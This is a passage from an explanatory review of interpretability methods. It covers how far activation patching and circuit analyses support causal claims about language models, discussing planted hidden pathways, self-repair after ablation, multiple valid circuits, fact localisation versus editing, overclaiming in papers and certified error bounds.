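Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested measures of this kind by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' answers did not change. They could then switch a pathway off to see whether a successful patch had depended on it. In one task, the models had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Two standard measures of distance had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking out the successful patches that depended on a hidden pathway, which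 is worse than chance. Those patches tended to be closer to natural activations than successful patches that did not depend on one.

Checking activations later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen reran each patch while keeping every later feed-forward unit within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer. If the patch then lost much of its effect, it had relied on unusual activity. This test had AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their normal ranges. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC was between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards natural combinations beforehand helped in some cases but not all.

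The experiments also confirmed that training a direction makes the problem worse. On the "he" or "she" task, when the hidden pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81 to 100 per cent of distributed alignment search's successes came mainly through them. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share to under 5 per cent, but also lowered the success rate somewhat.

In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches made by standard methods. It flagged many more in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using either the direction it had originally found or the direction in which activations vary most. On a task about matching verbs to subjects, 49 of the 154 successes then seemed to rely on unusual later activity. The test caught 80 to 94 per cent of the pathways Liu and Chen had planted that push individual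 units out of range, so the low figure for standard methods suggests that those methods rarely use such pathways. But it caught at most 2.6 per cent of the planted pathways that worked through unusual combinations, so it could easily have missed natural ones.

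## How far a successful intervention supports a general claim

Suppose a researcher finds an activation in a language model that seems to encode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. When the researcher changes it from its plural value to its singular value, the model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". If the researcher has ruled out every side effect that could spoil the manipulation, the experiment shows that this activation affects the verb in the sentences tested. Researchers often also claim that the model needs the activation, that it belongs to *the* mechanism for agreement, or that the result holds for untested sentences. Any of these claims could be false even if the experiment was faultless.

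### Grammatical number on the three rungs

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's ladder to match claims about a network's internals to the evidence they require. Suppose a linear probe reads the subject's grammatical number from layer 8 with 95 per cent accuracy. This supports the associational claim that number is decodable from layer 8 in similar sentences, but it does not show that the model uses the information. The probe may not even be detecting number; it could be relying on word length, since English plurals tend to be longer than singulars.

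Suppose a researcher takes 200 sentences with plural subjects and patches in the activation from matching singular ones, and the average probability of a plural verb falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This supports the interventional claim that changing the activation lowers the probability by 0.4 on average in these sentences. The average would be the same whether the probability fell by 0.4 in every sentence or by 0.8 in half of them and not at all in the rest.

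A counterfactual claim concerns a single run, such as the claim that a model that wrote "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" would have written "is" if an activation had taken the value it has for a singular subject. We can check this by rerunning the sentence with that one change, keeping the input and any random choices fixed, because the network is itself a structural causal model. Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable in practice, because checking them requires a structural causal model that specifies what stays fixed. That seems too strict for claims about activations, but their caution is justified for the claim that the model would have written "is" if it had represented the subject as singular. That claim also requires the activation to carry number and nothing else that affects the verb. Even then, the answer would hold only for this sentence.

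### Sufficient or necessary

A hypothetical small model has two pathways, p and q, each of which is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. The model writes "are" if p or q is 1.

| Subject and intervention | p | q | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, no change | 1 | 1 | are |
| Plural, p ablated | 0 | 1 | are |
| Plural, q ablated | 1 | 0 | are |
| Plural, both ablated | 0 | 0 | is |
| Singular, p set to its plural value | 1 | 0 | are |

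Setting either pathway to its plural value in a singular sentence is enough to make the model write "are", but ablating either one alone changes nothing. Each pathway is therefore sufficient for the plural verb but not necessary, and a researcher who only ablated them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the model wrote "are" only when both pathways had their plural values, each would be necessary but not sufficient.

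A patch that produces "are" therefore does not show that the model would fail without the patched component. Joshi and colleagues describe the component as a control handle and point out that other pathways may work equally well. A researcher has to ablate p and q together to find out that they back each other up. Testing every combination of components quickly takes a lot of compute. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

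### Self-repair

In this example, q is active all along, but in real language models, some components change what they do after a researcher removes another. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

"The Hydra Effect" measures the importance of each layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer while the other layers keep their normal outputs. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when we ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

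When the researchers ablated an attention layer, later layers made up for some of the loss. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was ablated. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

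McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show two ways ablation can have no effect. The input supplies a number u, a component x copies it, and the output is x + f, where f is a later component's response. Let u be 3.

- With self-repair, f is 0 as long as x equals u, but becomes 3 if x takes any other value. The output is normally 3 + 0 = 3, and after x is set to zero it is 0 + 3 = 3.
- With erasure, f is always −x. The output is normally 3 − 3 = 0, and after x is set to zero it is 0 + 0 = 0.

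In both cases x has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of zero. With erasure, x never makes a difference to the output, whereas with self-repair, x produced the output in the normal run and the backup contributed nothing. If we hold f at its normal value of 0, setting x to zero changes the output from 3 to 0. McGrath and colleagues suggest that theories of actual causation, which concern the causes of particular events, may help decide whether the original component or its backup is responsible for an output. For the normal run, the original component seems the better answer.

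An earlier guess was that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off and so favors networks that have backups. The model in this study was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair after ablating single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of model. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

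Part of this effect involves no backup at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, and dividing by a smaller factor S′ enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer, the change in the right word's logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

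Suppose the original logit is 12, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27. The 2 per cent rescaling has offset almost half of the head's contribution, although no other component has compensated for the ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

Compensation also occurs in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, layers tend to undo part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones. The size of the correction depended on how strongly the previous layer had contributed. If one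 layer adds 5 to a logit and the next responds by removing 2, ablating the first lowers the logit by only 3. Such correction cannot explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that important components are more likely to have backups. Ablation still gives some information, since the backups usually compensate only partially.

### Several explanations of one network

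The model with two pathways also has more than one circuit. A circuit containing only p gives the right verb for every sentence, and so does one containing only q. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One of their networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as if it were a separate network, and 85 always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

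Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. There are many ways to compute "exclusive or". One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "a without b" and for "b without a", and accept either. They tested two algorithms, looking for groups of units that matched each algorithm's internal variables under every interchange intervention. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in all. This ambiguity did not depend on the unrestricted alignments that can make any algorithm fit.

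The ambiguity increased with network size. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the ambiguity, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

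These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate explanations. But two different algorithms that both pass every interchange test do give conflicting accounts of how the network works. Language models perform more complicated tasks, which might give researchers more ways to tell algorithms apart. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models could be different, but want an explanation of why the problem would disappear. In their experiments, preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one.

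### Locating a fact and editing it

A successful intervention might also seem to show where a network stores information. Kevin Meng and colleagues, who developed the editing method ROME, used causal tracing to locate facts. They ran a model on a prompt about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower and added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored activations to their noise-free values, a few at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, and ROME edits one of these blocks.

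If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the same place. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this and found that the tracing result for a fact barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit. The choice of layer alone predicted an edit's success much better.

Tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows which activations can carry a fact during a particular run. An edit changes the parameters for every run, and it succeeds if the new parameters produce the new answer. They can do this by adding a signal that outweighs the old one, even in a layer that had nothing to do with the original fact.

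Mueller and colleagues recommend different standards for different goals. An explanation should be faithful to the original model and understandable to people, while an edit should work on its intended task, including on new examples, with few side effects. Retraining every parameter, for instance, might change the answer very effectively but could also change much else.

### From tested prompts to new ones

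An average effect depends on which prompts the researcher tests. Suppose patching the number activation lowers the probability of a plural verb by 0.6 in short sentences, but by only 0.1 when a long clause separates the subject from the verb. If 80 per cent of the test sentences are short, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. If only 20 per cent are short, the average is 0.2.

A researcher who knows the effect on each kind of sentence can calculate the average effect for any mixture of the two, as long as the effect within each kind stays the same. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general theory of when causal results carry over to new settings, which they call transportability. But if the test contained no questions or no French, reweighting its results cannot show how the patch affects the missing kind of sentence.

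Joshi and colleagues list failures to generalize, including edits that fail when the input is paraphrased and probes that stop working when the data change. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers seldom measure generality, because doing so requires carefully chosen examples that differ from the original ones.

A causal claim can explain something even if it holds only within limits. The equation in Woodward's plant example explains growth, although it does not hold for flooded plants. Similarly, a result about grammatical agreement in English can explain GPT-2's behaviour even if it does not hold for larger models. Joshi and colleagues include a checklist in which they ask researchers to state such limits.

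### How papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often claims are worded more strongly than the evidence supports. They placed each claim on the ladder twice, once for the method behind it and once for its wording. For example, activation patching counted as interventional, while words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" counted as counterfactual.

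Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5 per cent) were worded more strongly than the evidence supported, 76 by one rung and 23 by two. In a typical one-rung gap, a paper described a patching result as the discovery of "the circuit". Abstracts overstated the evidence no more than the rest of the papers did.

The figure depends heavily on how one reads ordinary verbs. The coding rules treated "may encode" like "encodes". In 12 cases the gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", and counting those as harmless lowers the share to 47 per cent. The rules also conflict with the checklist published alongside them, which places "X encodes Y" on the associational rung. By the checklist's standard, a researcher who trains a probe and reports that a layer "encodes" number has claimed nothing beyond the evidence.

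The coding was also uncertain. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did most of it. The researchers checked 43 claims against the original papers, and 84 per cent needed no correction. When seven language models, including Opus 4.5, recoded all the claims under identical instructions, their estimates ranged from 34 to 66 per cent, and Opus 4.5's fell to 42 per cent. The papers were not a random sample either. "About half" is a fair summary of the original coding, but not a precise estimate for the field. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers could misunderstand the papers, and does not show that the findings are wrong.

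### Tests that a false claim would fail

A carefully worded claim can still rest on a chance result. Philosophers of science call a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. A score reported without an error rate gives readers little idea of how severe the test was. If a researcher tests all 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about seven heads will seem to matter even if none does.

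In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues demonstrated this danger by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people. They tested thousands of locations in the scan without correcting for the number of tests, and some seemed to show brain activity. *The dead salmons of AI interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and others, argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, because many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

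A random network is a useful comparison because an effect that appears just as strongly in it cannot be evidence of something the trained model learned. Such comparisons have exposed problems with saliency maps and with flexible alignments. But they are not severe tests of every claim. Two rival algorithms might both fit a trained network far better than a random one, in which case the comparison would not favour either algorithm.

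Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to attach error rates to interventional results. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and how often each kind should count. The claim then concerns the average score over that population, and the experiment estimates it from a sample. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is within

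√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true average. With 1,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is about 0.043, so a measured interchange-intervention accuracy of 0.90 means the true figure is probably between 0.857 and 0.943. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 18,400 tests.

Researchers often check their results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems good enough, which makes the ordinary margin too narrow. Asiaee gives wider margins that remain valid however often researchers check. The simplest version more than doubles the margin after 1,000 tests, to about 0.095. A more elaborate version, which accounts for how much the scores vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments.

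The method also lets researchers look for failures. Suppose one kind of intervention makes up 10 per cent of the stated population and fails 40 per cent of the time, while the rest fail 2 per cent of the time. A researcher who devotes half the tests to the first kind will see 21 per cent of all tests fail. Weighting each kind's failure rate by its share of the population gives the correct overall rate, 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 per cent.

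In tests on image classifiers and on GPT-2's circuit for the task with Anna and Ben, the method confirmed some claims of high fidelity and showed that some apparent differences between methods could be due to chance. It also showed that results depended on which interventions the researcher chose to count. But the guarantee covers only the stated population, not new kinds of prompt, and a rival algorithm could receive an equally good certificate.

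### Is usefulness enough?

Perhaps researchers should worry less about finding the right explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues propose judging interpretability work by its results on test tasks, chosen so that success would mean progress towards a larger goal. They would give less weight to measures of a method's internal quality, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations.

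There is a good case for the pragmatic view. Concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve, and steering can reliably make a model refuse requests, and neither result required a unique account of the mechanism. The pragmatic view also makes it less troubling that different circuits can explain the same behavior. As Méloux and colleagues point out, someone who only wants to predict and control a network can accept several incompatible explanations if they all serve that purpose.

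Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about the larger goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail later. They compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet will reveal the difference. Similarly, if a researcher's examples always change sentiment and topic together, a direction that seems to control sentiment may also control topic. Nobody would notice until sentiment and topic varied separately in use. With a theory of what the data can identify, the researcher could predict this failure and see which examples were missing.

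The reply is right about the risk, but a pragmatist could add test tasks in which sentiment and topic vary separately. Theoretical guarantees also depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework predicts failures. Their argument is strongest where realistic tests are hard to build. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse all known harmful requests may not work on a kind that nobody has thought of yet.
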